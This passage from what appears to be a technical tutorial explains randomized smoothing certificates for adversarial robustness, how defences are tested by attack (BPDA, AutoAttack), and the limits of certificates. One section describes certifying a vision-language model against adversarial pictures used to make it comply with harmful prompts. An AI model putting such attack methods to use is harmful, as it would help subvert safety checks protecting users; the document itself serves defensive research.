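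## Matching the noise to the attacker's perturbations

All the radii in the previous section are ℓ2 distances, but many attacks are not bounded by ℓ2 distance. Adversarial training, for instance, usually targets ℓ∞ budgets such as 4 or 8 grey levels per colour value. A defender can convert an ℓ2 certificate to cover such a threat or look for noise that gives a guarantee against it directly.

### Converting a certificate between norms

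If an attacker changes each of d inputs by at most ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most ε√d. It reaches that length when every input changes by the full amount. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the general rule for ℓp norms with p ≥ 2:

$$r_p=\frac{R}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}}$$

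A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, the square root of which is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 1/388 in every input, or 0.66 grey levels. Changing every input by 4 grey levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1. The best method in the previous section certified only 23.4% of ImageNet images at half that radius. With 100,000 samples, the sampling ceiling alone would require a σ of at least 1.6 to certify a radius of 6.1.

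The conversion shrinks the radius less for small images. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to changes of up to 2.3 grey levels in every input value. Fine-tuned diffusion denoising certified 65.5% of images at that radius, so it certifies at least as many at ε = 2/255 under ℓ∞. This is slightly more than the 63.2% certified by MTL-IBP, which used a much smaller network.

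A certified ℓ2 radius of R is also a certified ℓ1 radius of R, because the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ1 norm.

For Gaussian noise, these conversions are the best possible if the defender knows only the vote share, because the worst-case base classifier has a flat boundary that can face any direction. Other noise distributions have different worst cases, so they might give better guarantees.

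### Uniform and Laplace noise for ℓ1

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives certificates for more than a dozen families of noise. (This is not the team behind the 2021 ensemble.) Two of its ℓ1 certificates have short proofs. In both, class A wins a share ρ of the votes, and the attacker makes a change of total size r.

With uniform noise, each input receives a random value between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube around the image. If the attacker moves one input by r, the cube slides sideways, and a fraction r/(2λ) of it covers new ground. Class A can lose at most that fraction of the votes. Spreading the same total change over several inputs uncovers no more of the cube. Class A therefore keeps its majority as long as

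$$r<2\lambda\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)$$

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/λ) for each input, so small values are common and large ones become steadily rarer. The attacker's shift changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(r/λ). The other classes start with a combined share of 1 − ρ, which can grow by at most the same factor, and it stays below one half as long as

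$$r<\lambda\log\frac{1}{2(1-\rho)}$$

The next table compares the ℓ1 radii from these formulas and the Gaussian one when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per input.

| Vote share ρ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius until the vote share reaches about 93%. Beyond that it no longer gives the largest, because its certified radius can't exceed λ, which is 0.87 here, even when the vote is unanimous.

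In experiments, uniform noise won clearly. These are Yang and colleagues' certified accuracies, with the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

Networks are probably no more accurate under uniform noise than under Laplace or Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. Kumar and colleagues tested a family of distributions that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise and approaches uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, the shape had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy at a given standard deviation, so the advantage of uniform noise must come mainly from the certificate. Better training adds to this advantage. On ImageNet, stability training, which penalizes changes in the network's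 output under noise, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 4.0 from 25% to 39%.

Yang and colleagues also found which shape of noise gives the largest radius when class A barely wins. Among distributions whose density level sets enclose the same volumes, it is the Wulff crystal, a shape known from physics. This is a cube for ℓ1 attacks, a ball for ℓ2 attacks, and a complicated polytope for ℓ∞ attacks, though a ball does nearly as well as the polytope in high dimensions.

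Cube-shaped noise does very badly against the ℓ∞ attacker, even though the attacker's region is itself a cube. Suppose an attacker raises every input of a CIFAR-10 image by 2 grey levels. With uniform noise of standard deviation 0.5, the noise cubes around the original and altered images share less than a millionth of their volume. At a vote share of 99%, the uniform certificate covers changes of 0.1 grey levels per input, whereas the Gaussian one covers 5.4.

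### Why other noise can't rescue ℓ∞

Several teams proved in 2020 that no noise distribution can do fundamentally better than Gaussian noise under ℓ∞. Their assumptions differ.

Kumar and colleagues assume that every input receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. For two classes, their bound on the largest certifiable radius is

$$r_p\le\frac{\sigma}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

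The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the inputs and returns A if the sum is below a threshold. The sum of d independent noise values has a standard deviation of σ√d, because the values largely cancel out. An attacker who raises every input by ε raises the sum by εd. A change of about σ/√d per input is therefore enough to move the sum by one standard deviation and overturn the vote. The certificate has to allow for this classifier, since it could have produced the observed vote share.

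With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies a 224 × 224 image against changes of up to 0.76 grey levels per input. The upper bound for any independent noise of that strength is 2.3 grey levels, so certifying 4 grey levels with such noise would require a higher vote share.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. It allows any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier whenever the winning class leads by more than δ. Noisy copies of an image must then be hard to distinguish from noisy copies of any permitted perturbation of it, because otherwise some base classifier could classify them differently.

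The ℓ∞ attacker can move the image a distance of ε√d in many directions, and at least d/2 of these are perpendicular to one another. The noise has to spread over a comparable distance in each of them, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distances add up. The average variance per input must therefore be at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 d^{\,1-2/p}}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}$$

This formula does not depend on the dimension d under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the variance has to grow in proportion to d, but pixel values stay within a fixed range, so the noise obscures the image when d is large enough.

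The constant in this bound is loose. For ε = 4/255 on ImageNet and a lead of δ = 0.5, the bound requires a standard deviation of only 0.30, while the Gaussian certificate requires 9.0. The theorem shows how the noise must scale with dimension, but it doesn't by itself rule out a certificate at this ε.

The bounds also don't imply that a higher-resolution copy of the same picture is harder to certify. In the earlier example of averaging 2 × 2 blocks, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

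Yang and colleagues proved the most general limit, which holds however the noise varies with the image. They assume only that some classifier can distinguish noisy copies of two inputs a distance of 1 apart. The certifiable ℓp radius then shrinks with dimension for every p above 2, at the same rate as for Gaussian noise, and it can't grow with dimension under ℓ1 or ℓ2.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues as evidence that ℓ2 radii also shrink as the number of inputs, d, grows. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ in any dimension. The ℓ2 radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as d grows.

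Reducing the dimension is one way to avoid a barrier that depends on it. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies the noise in a lower-dimensional space, which leaves out features that carry little statistical information but that an attacker could exploit.

### Double sampling

All these barriers apply to certificates that use only the vote share. The classifiers in the proofs, such as the one that adds up every pixel, probably don't resemble trained networks, and a defender could rule them out with more measurements.

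In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure the share of correct votes twice, first with the noise that defines the smoothed classifier and then with another distribution, such as the same noise restricted to a ball around the image. A flat boundary that caused the errors in the first measurement would usually cause errors inside the ball too. If the second measurement shows almost none, the defender can rule out that boundary and certify a larger radius.

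This would give the exact radius for a two-class problem if the second distribution covered precisely the region where the base classifier returns one of the classes, but nobody knows that region for a real network.

Li and colleagues' main theorem therefore makes a weaker assumption, which they call concentration. The base classifier must make essentially no errors on noise up to a certain length, where a fixed share of Gaussian noise is shorter than that. For sufficiently large d, the method then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least

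$$0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d$$

Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ in any dimension, or about 2.6 grey levels at σ = 0.5. This is consistent with the barriers, because their proofs depend on classifiers that the assumption excludes.

The theorem also requires a different kind of noise. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have a length close to σ√d. Li and colleagues use a generalized Gaussian distribution, whose vectors vary much more in length, and prove that the radius couldn't grow like √d without this change.

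Sampling error removes most of the theoretical gain. Li and colleagues draw 50,000 samples from each distribution. Even if the classifier is correct on every sample from the second distribution, the defender can conclude only that the error rate is below about 0.015%. In their simulations, this small uncertainty quickly suppresses the growth with dimension.

For networks trained on images with the new noise added, double sampling raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. But Cohen and colleagues had already certified 19% of ImageNet images at that radius with ordinary Gaussian noise. With consistency regularization, double sampling reached 22.6%, compared with 24% for ordinary smoothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet beat the best results from ordinary smoothing, but they suggest that training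 designed for it might help it do so.

### Rotations and edits to discrete inputs

A small rotation can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, so no realistic ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget covers it. But an attacker who can only rotate the picture controls a single number, the angle, so the defender can randomize the angle instead of the pixels. The smoothed classifier rotates the picture by many random angles, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the base classifier's most frequent answer.

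If the attacker has already rotated the picture by β, a further random rotation by θ gives a total of β + θ. The attack only shifts the average angle, so the Gaussian theorem applies in one dimension, and the prediction is stable for every |β| below σΦ⁻¹(ρ). With σ = 30° and a vote share ρ of 90%, this covers rotations of up to 38° in either direction, regardless of the number of pixels.

Digital images complicate this argument because each rotation estimates new pixel values from neighbouring ones, so two successive rotations don't give exactly the same image as one rotation by the total angle. A valid certificate must bound this difference, for example in ℓ2, and account for it with additional noise on the pixels. In 2020, Fischer, Baader and Vechev published a certified defence that uses randomized smoothing against image transformations.

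Adding a small number to a discrete input such as a word makes no sense, so the natural budget is the number of words an attacker may replace. Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation (2019) addresses threats of this kind by hiding most of the input. The base classifier receives only k of the input's d components, chosen at random, and the smoothed classifier again takes a majority vote.

If the attacker replaces r words, the base classifier's view changes only when it includes at least one of them. This happens with probability

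$$\Delta=1-\binom{d-r}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

The vote share ρ can fall by at most Δ, so the prediction is stable if ρ − Δ is above one half. If the classifier is given 10 words of a 100-word text, Δ is 0.35 for four replaced words and 0.42 for five. A vote share of 90% therefore certifies the prediction against any four replacements, whether the new words are synonyms or nonsense.

Showing fewer words strengthens the certificate but makes the text harder to classify. The argument covers only replacements, because inserting or deleting a word shifts every word after it, which would count as many separate changes against the budget.

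### Images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and writes an answer. The answer isn't one of a fixed set of classes, so randomized smoothing can't take a vote over the answers directly. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) make voting possible by sorting the answers into classes.

One method for models that take both a picture and a text prompt keeps the prompt fixed, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture and collects an answer for each copy. A second language model, called the oracle, labels every answer as harmful or harmless. The combined system is then an ordinary two-class classifier, so the usual randomized smoothing theorem gives an ℓ2 radius for the picture. The same approach works for a robot with a fixed list of actions, or for answers that the oracle groups by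 meaning.

The oracle can make mistakes. If it mislabels answers of both kinds at the same rate e, and a share q of the answers receives the label "harmless", the true share is

$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

When q is above one half and e is below it, p is at least as large as q. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a defender can use q without knowing the error rate.

This conclusion fails if the oracle makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of those correctly but mislabels a fifth of the harmful ones as harmless. It then labels 56% of the answers as harmless, although most are harmful. The certificate would still hold for the oracle's majority label, but that label would be wrong.

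Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, using harmful prompts that earlier researchers had paired with adversarial pictures to make models comply. With σ = 0.5, the average radius was similar to those of image classifiers. Using 100 samples instead of 10,000 cut the radius by about half. On four graphics processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. Some prompts got no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful answers even without an attack.

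These guarantees cover only small changes to the picture. At σ = 0.5, 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.6, which is about one grey level per input value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture. The certificate applies only to the majority label, so any single answer may still be harmful.

The guarantee does not cover changes to the prompt. Seferis and colleagues leave these for future work because text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise. A certificate against a few replaced words would only partly solve the problem, since an attacker can usually rewrite the whole prompt.

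### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Adding noise to an image can produce copies that couldn't occur in practice, or that are too unclear for the base classifier to label. A defender may want to discard these copies and count only those in a feasible set. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* examines how this affects the certificate. The feasible set limits only which noisy copies count, so the attacker can still move the image in any direction.

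If the defender discards nine copies in ten and the classifier labels 90% of the rest as class A, only 9% of all the copies are both kept and labeled A. The Gaussian theorem limits how fast this 9% can change as the image moves, but it doesn't directly limit the change in the 90%, because the number of copies kept changes too.

The paper gives an example with a single input and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which the classifier labels 0, and values above 1, which it labels 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the majority changes at zero, which is only 0.1 from the input.

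Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this. Label 0 then has 18.4% of the total and label 1 has 13.6%. With these shares, Cohen and colleagues' general formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. This correction works for any fixed filter, leaves the predictions unchanged and needs no extra runs of the network.

The correction is unnecessary if the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The share of surviving votes then gives a valid radius on its own. The set of images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1 is convex, for example. For some other sets, a bound on how widely the surviving copies spread can give a larger radius than the corrected count does.

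Moving an unsuitable copy back into the feasible set, instead of discarding it, causes no problem because this step becomes part of the base classifier. Computing radii from the surviving votes alone is an error that affects real systems. The paper reports that a publicly released confidence filter changed its predictions inside such radii.

### Choosing the noise from the threat

The defender should randomize whatever the attacker can change, and choose the noise distribution that overlaps most with its shifted copy under the worst shift the attacker is allowed. This leads to the following choices for the threats above.

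| What the budget limits | What to randomize | Certified budget at vote share ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | every input, uniformly between −λ and λ | 2λ(ρ − ½) |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | every input, with Gaussian noise | σΦ⁻¹(ρ) |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | every input, with Gaussian noise | σΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d |
| Angle of rotation | the angle, with Gaussian noise, plus pixel noise | σΦ⁻¹(ρ), if the pixel noise covers the estimation error |
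| Number of replaced inputs | which k of the d inputs the classifier sees | largest r with Δ < ρ − ½ |

For an ℓ∞ threat, the defender should compute ε√d, the ℓ2 radius that the smoothed classifier must reach, before training anything. On CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Even with double sampling, Li and colleagues certified only 17.6% of images at a radius of 1.75 for a model trained with consistency regularization. IBP training gave a five-layer network a certified accuracy of 29.1% at ε = 8/255, so IBP is the better choice for that budget.

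## Testing a smoothed model by attack

Smooth activations and smoothed losses come with no certificate, so the evidence for a model's robustness is that attacks on it have failed. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the search missed one, and a tester has to determine which.

### How earlier defences passed their tests

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking. New attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. The two defences without masking both used adversarial training, and the stronger one, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

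The masking arose in several ways, and each needed its own remedy. Some defences contained a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change in the pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise a pixel from 100 to 108, which moves its rounded value from 96 to 112, twice the change the attacker made.

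Athalye's team attacked defences that contain a non-differentiable step by running them unchanged in the forward pass and replacing that step with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For rounding, the approximation can return its input unchanged. The gradients are slightly wrong, but following them over many steps still leads to adversarial examples.

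Other defences made random changes to the input. One, from Cihang Xie, resized and padded each image at random. A gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attack has to average gradients over many draws. This attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

The remaining defences passed the image through a long loop of computations before classifying it. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, less than one part in 10^15 is left. The attackers searched only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, so they could skip the loop when computing gradients.

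### Why smoothness helps the attacker

Smooth activations make an attack stronger. Xie and colleagues attacked two trained ReLU networks with a single PGD step, computing the gradient first with ReLU's own slope and then with the slope of Parametric Softplus, which amounts to applying BPDA to ReLU. The change lowered accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one.

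The networks were the same in both attacks, so the lost points were never real robustness. ReLU's kink had only made the attack less accurate. If a kink weakens attacks and a smooth function doesn't, testing both kinds of network with the same PGD attack should, if anything, overstate the ReLU network's robustness relative to the smooth network's. The results of Bai's team fit this, since GELU's lead over ReLU grew as the attacks got stronger. But the effect is small for adversarially trained networks, at 0.7 points for a single step.

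A network with a smooth activation can still mask its gradients, for example by producing class scores so far apart that the cross-entropy loss goes flat.

### Five warning signs, applied to the SiLU network

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because it is flawed rather than because the model is robust. One is that an iterative attack does worse than a single-step attack. Another is that accuracy stays above zero when the attacker has an unlimited budget, since such an attacker can replace the whole image.

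Xie and colleagues ran checks on their ResNet-50 with SiLU, the network that scored 42.3% on ImageNet at ε = 4. The table compares their results with the five signs.

| Warning sign | SiLU ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| One step does better than many | no sign of it; more steps kept lowering accuracy |
| A larger budget doesn't help the attacker | absent; ε = 8 lowered accuracy by more than 25 points |
| Some images survive a very large budget | absent; the attack always succeeded at ε = 16 |
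| Attacks without gradients beat PGD | not reported |
| Random search finds examples that PGD misses | not reported |

Accuracy was 48.7% against 5 steps of PGD, 43.7% against 10, 42.7% against 50 and 42.3% against 200. The last 150 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so running the same attack for longer would achieve little.

The collapse at ε = 16 shows that PGD gets usable gradients from this network. Neither result shows that PGD found every adversarial example at ε = 4. All four runs maximize the same loss with the same update rule, so they can all get stuck in the same places.

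The paper also includes a plot of the loss around one randomly chosen image, where the SiLU network's surface looks much smoother than the ReLU network's. The plot adds little evidence, because the loss would also look smooth if it were flat only because the network was overconfident.

Passing all five checks wouldn't be conclusive either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and argue that the five signs don't cover every case of masking. Athalye's team said the same when they published the list. A warning sign is good evidence that an evaluation has gone wrong, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound.

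### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

Xie and colleagues obtained their ImageNet robustness figures using PGD alone. The usual next step is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, shrinking it when progress stalls. This removes a setting that a defender could get wrong, by accident or otherwise. One of them maximizes the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss built from the class scores z:

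$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The loss is the negative of the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 3 and the next two classes score 2 and 0, the loss is −1/3. Multiplying every score by 200 leaves it at −1/3, so making a network more confident by scaling up its scores can't flatten this loss. The full version of AutoAttack uses this loss to target particular wrong classes, one after another.

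The third attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, demonstrate the difference on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a published robust network. The network classified 46 of the clean images correctly, and an ordinary PGD attack left 29 of these, or 58%. The self-adjusting attack on the cross-entropy loss left 27. The attack on the second loss then broke one more, for a robust accuracy of 52%. (With so few images the exact figures mean little. The network scores 59.5% under the full AutoAttack on the benchmark.)

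For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the closest guide is the study by Bai's team. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points for their ReLU network and 4.8 for their GELU network when they switched from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack. If the SiLU network lost about as much, its 42.3% would become roughly 37%. This is a guess based on a different training recipe, but it suggests that the network's lead over ReLU is more reliable than its absolute score. Xie and colleagues released their models, so anyone can run AutoAttack on them to check.

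Xie and colleagues used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, while SiLU and ELU fell behind ReLU. The attack probably doesn't explain the poor scores, because the SiLU and ELU networks had already learned their training images less well. SiLU's training error was 4.1 points higher than ReLU's, and ELU's was 10.6 points higher.

### Smoothing methods on the leaderboard

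RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack scores. Its early results help check the loss-smoothing methods, which are most at risk of flattening the loss without removing the adversarial examples. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* included CURE, the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the local linearization of Qin and colleagues. The table compares RobustBench's CIFAR-10 scores at ε = 8 with those from the original papers.

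| Method | PGD-type attack in the original paper | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 45.8% | 44.0% |
| CURE | 41.1% | 38.5% |
| Local linearization | 52.8% | 52.8% |

CURE lost 2.6 points, slightly more than adversarial training, and local linearization lost nothing. These penalties don't seem to have produced much false robustness.

The same list includes a network with a highly non-smooth activation function, k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can therefore make the layer's output jump. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.5%, less than half that of plain adversarial training. Four other published defences on the list scored below 2%.

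Croce and colleagues accept only models that in general have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimization loop on their input. These rules exclude the sources of masking that Athalye's team had exploited. They matter because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, which a defence could evade without being robust. For the same reason, the leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and lists the lowest known accuracy.

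The top CIFAR-10 score rose only from 65.9% in late 2020 to 66.6% by early 2022. The top three models were large convolutional networks of the same design, trained with extra real or generated images. It is hard to judge activation functions from the ranking because most entries list only the network's size and type. One exception, a network using the learned SiLU variant of Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, ranked fourteenth with 61.6%. Networks of the same size ranked both above and below it, but they also differed in training method.

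Progress on ImageNet has been faster. In 2024, AdvXL, a network from Wang's team, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller budget of ε = 4. It is a type of Transformer that uses GELU by default.

### Attacking a classifier that votes

A classifier built by randomized smoothing uses random noise, so an ordinary attack on it would give misleading results. The classifier predicts by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so the attack has to lower the correct class's average probability over those copies, as SmoothAdv does during training.

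A single noisy copy gives a poor estimate of the gradient of this average. Suppose the average slope for each pixel has size 0.1, and the slopes on individual copies follow a Gaussian distribution around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single copy then gives the right sign for only 54% of the pixels. An ℓ∞ step that follows those signs moves the score 8% as far as it would with every sign right, because the wrong moves cancel most of the right ones. Averaging over 100 copies gets 84% of the signs right, and 1,000 copies get 99.9%. Taking many steps with fresh noise partly makes up for small samples, but a weak attack can easily make a noisy model look robust.

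One can also attack the base classifier once and try the resulting image on the smoothed classifier. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues measured how well such examples transfer on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020). They defined the strength of an attack as the certified radius of the wrong answer at the attacked image. A large radius means that the smoothed classifier gives the same wrong answer for all images in a large region around that one.

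Dimitrov and colleagues compared ordinary PGD examples with points from the middle of regions in which every image provably fools the base classifier. On average, the PGD examples were only 16% to 48% as strong as the central points. They suspect that this is because adversarial examples are denser around the central points. An isolated adversarial example may be surrounded mostly by correctly classified images, so the majority vote over its noisy copies is still correct.

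Once the search ends, the tester should rerun the prediction algorithm with fresh noise, because the attack may have fitted the noise samples it used. The tester should also count forced abstentions separately from wrong answers.

### Attacking beyond the certified radius

Attacks are an easy way to check certification code. Inside the certified radius, an attack should almost never change the smoothed classifier's answer. If attacks succeed more often than the certificate's failure probability allows, the implementation has an error, such as a filter on the noisy copies that the proof doesn't account for.

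Attacks outside the certified radius R measure how conservative the certificate is. If the base classifier were linear, an adversarial example would lie just beyond R. Neural networks aren't linear, so Cohen and colleagues tested the bound by running a PGD-style attack at multiples of R on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25.

A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. Success at 1.5R proves that the true radius is below 1.5R, so the certified radius R is at least two-thirds of it. Failure at 1.5R could mean that the image is much safer than its certificate implies or that the attack was too weak. A gap between the certified and true radii doesn't contradict the theorem, which is tight only for the worst-case base classifier.

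### When robust and certified accuracy aren't comparable

Papers often report robust and certified accuracy together, as upper and lower estimates of the same quantity. This is valid only if both figures cover the same inputs and attacks.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) smooths language models that label network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. It adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set, such as packet sizes. Li reports that 91.4% to 100% of predictions survived an attack, whereas certified accuracy was 59.4% to 81.7%.

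The first range counts only traffic that the model classified correctly before the attack. The second counts all traffic, so every ordinary mistake and abstention lowers it. The attack budget is also measured in ℓ∞, while the certificates use the same number as an ℓ2 radius, which covers far fewer changes. Li points out both mismatches. The table gives estimates of their size, based on details in the paper, for an attack with ε = 0.05 on features scaled to a common range.

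| | CIC-IDS-2018 | HIKARI-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Survived, of correctly classified traffic | 91.4% | 98.4% |
| Survived, of all traffic (estimate) | 72% | 87% |
| Certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, of all traffic | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| Certified against the full ℓ∞ budget, of all traffic | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The second row multiplies the first by the smoothed model's accuracy without an attack, which was 79% on the first dataset and 88% on the second. The apparent gap shrinks from 24 and 17 points to about 5 on each dataset when both figures use the same denominator. It widens to about 17 and 22 points when they also use the same threat, because an attacker who changes 14 or 25 features by 0.05 each can reach an ℓ2 distance of 0.19 or 0.25.

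At ε = 0.15, the required distances are 0.56 and 0.75. With σ = 0.25 and 200 samples, no certified radius can exceed 0.46, so the certified accuracy against the full budget is zero. The reported figures of 59.4% and 70.0% are for the smaller ℓ2 radius of 0.15.

The attack also looks weak. With triple the budget, its success rate stayed at 8.6% on the first dataset and fell from 1.6% to zero on the second. A success rate that doesn't rise with the budget is one of the five warning signs. Li built the adversarial examples against a separate decision-tree model and transferred them, so they never targeted the language model's averaged prediction.

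The wide gap between the two measures probably comes more from the weak attack and the theorem's worst-case assumption than from the statistical bound. Li attributes the gap to the bound being conservative with only 200 samples, but using 1,000 samples raised certified accuracy by just 1.2 points on average and by 4.1 at most.

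## Reading a certificate: what it covers and what it leaves out

Written out in one sentence, a randomized smoothing certificate for an input x means:

*With probability at least 99.9% over the noise drawn during certification, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input at an ℓ2 distance of less than R from x.*

The certificate does not guarantee that the predicted class of x is correct, that no one has already tampered with x, or that the prediction will stay the same under changes other than a small ℓ2 shift. People who misread certificates usually assume one of these.

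### Which classifier, how often and how far

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. A developer who certifies it but then runs the base network once on each clean image to save time has no guarantee. Retraining the network or changing σ also voids the old certificates.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows any base classifier, but Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that the classifier's answers must not depend on earlier queries. Suppose a program returns class A for its first million calls and class B afterwards. Certifying x with 100,000 votes would give A a large radius, but the program would later return B for x itself.

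The 99.9% is a probability over the random noise, not over images or attacks. For a given image, the smoothed classifier either is constant within R or isn't, and at most one certification run in a thousand draws noise that produces too large a radius. Among 10,000 certified images, up to about ten on average have false certificates, and the developer can't tell which ones.

To save time, a developer can draw the noise once and reuse it for every image. The average number of false certificates stays the same, but the errors may then occur together. Reuse is also valid only if nobody chose the images after seeing the noise, which is true of a fixed test set but may not be true of an attacker's inputs.

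The certificate also covers only one norm and one radius. Converting the radius to ℓ∞ shrinks it sharply for large images, and even a small rotation usually changes an image by more than the radius allows. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that R means little without knowing the data. A ball of radius 2 around an image might contain every other image in one dataset and none in another.

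### A constant answer can be wrong

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same within the certified radius, but that answer can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a random classifier that ignores its input and returns one particular class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, every input would get a certificate with a radius of about 0.34, but on a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right 10% of the time.

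Certified accuracy reveals this classifier's poor performance, because it counts only correct answers and would also be 10%. But computing it requires the true labels. A tester has these, while the operator of a deployed system sees only an answer and a radius for each new image.

Realistic classifiers have the same problem to a lesser degree. The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues smoothed at σ = 0.25 gave a wrong answer 30% of the time with 10,000 samples per image. Any wrong answer that clearly wins more than half the votes also gets a certificate.

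A certificate has a different meaning when the model predicts something other than a class. Figueiredo and colleagues guarantee that a vehicle's predicted path stays within a stated region with at least a stated probability, but the true path may still lie outside that region.

### Altered images with valid certificates

The certified ball is centred on the image the system receives, which may not be the image the camera took. Suppose the received image has a certified radius of 0.5. If an attacker made it by changing the original by a distance of 0.3, the original lies inside the ball, so the attack did not change the classifier's answer. If the distance was 3, the original lies outside the ball, and the certificate provides no information about it.

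*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can make a smoothed classifier give a wrong answer and issue a certificate for it. The attack makes changes to an image that are large in ℓ2 distance but inconspicuous to a person. In one example, the altered image had a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The certificates were technically correct, since the wrong answer was constant within the stated radius.

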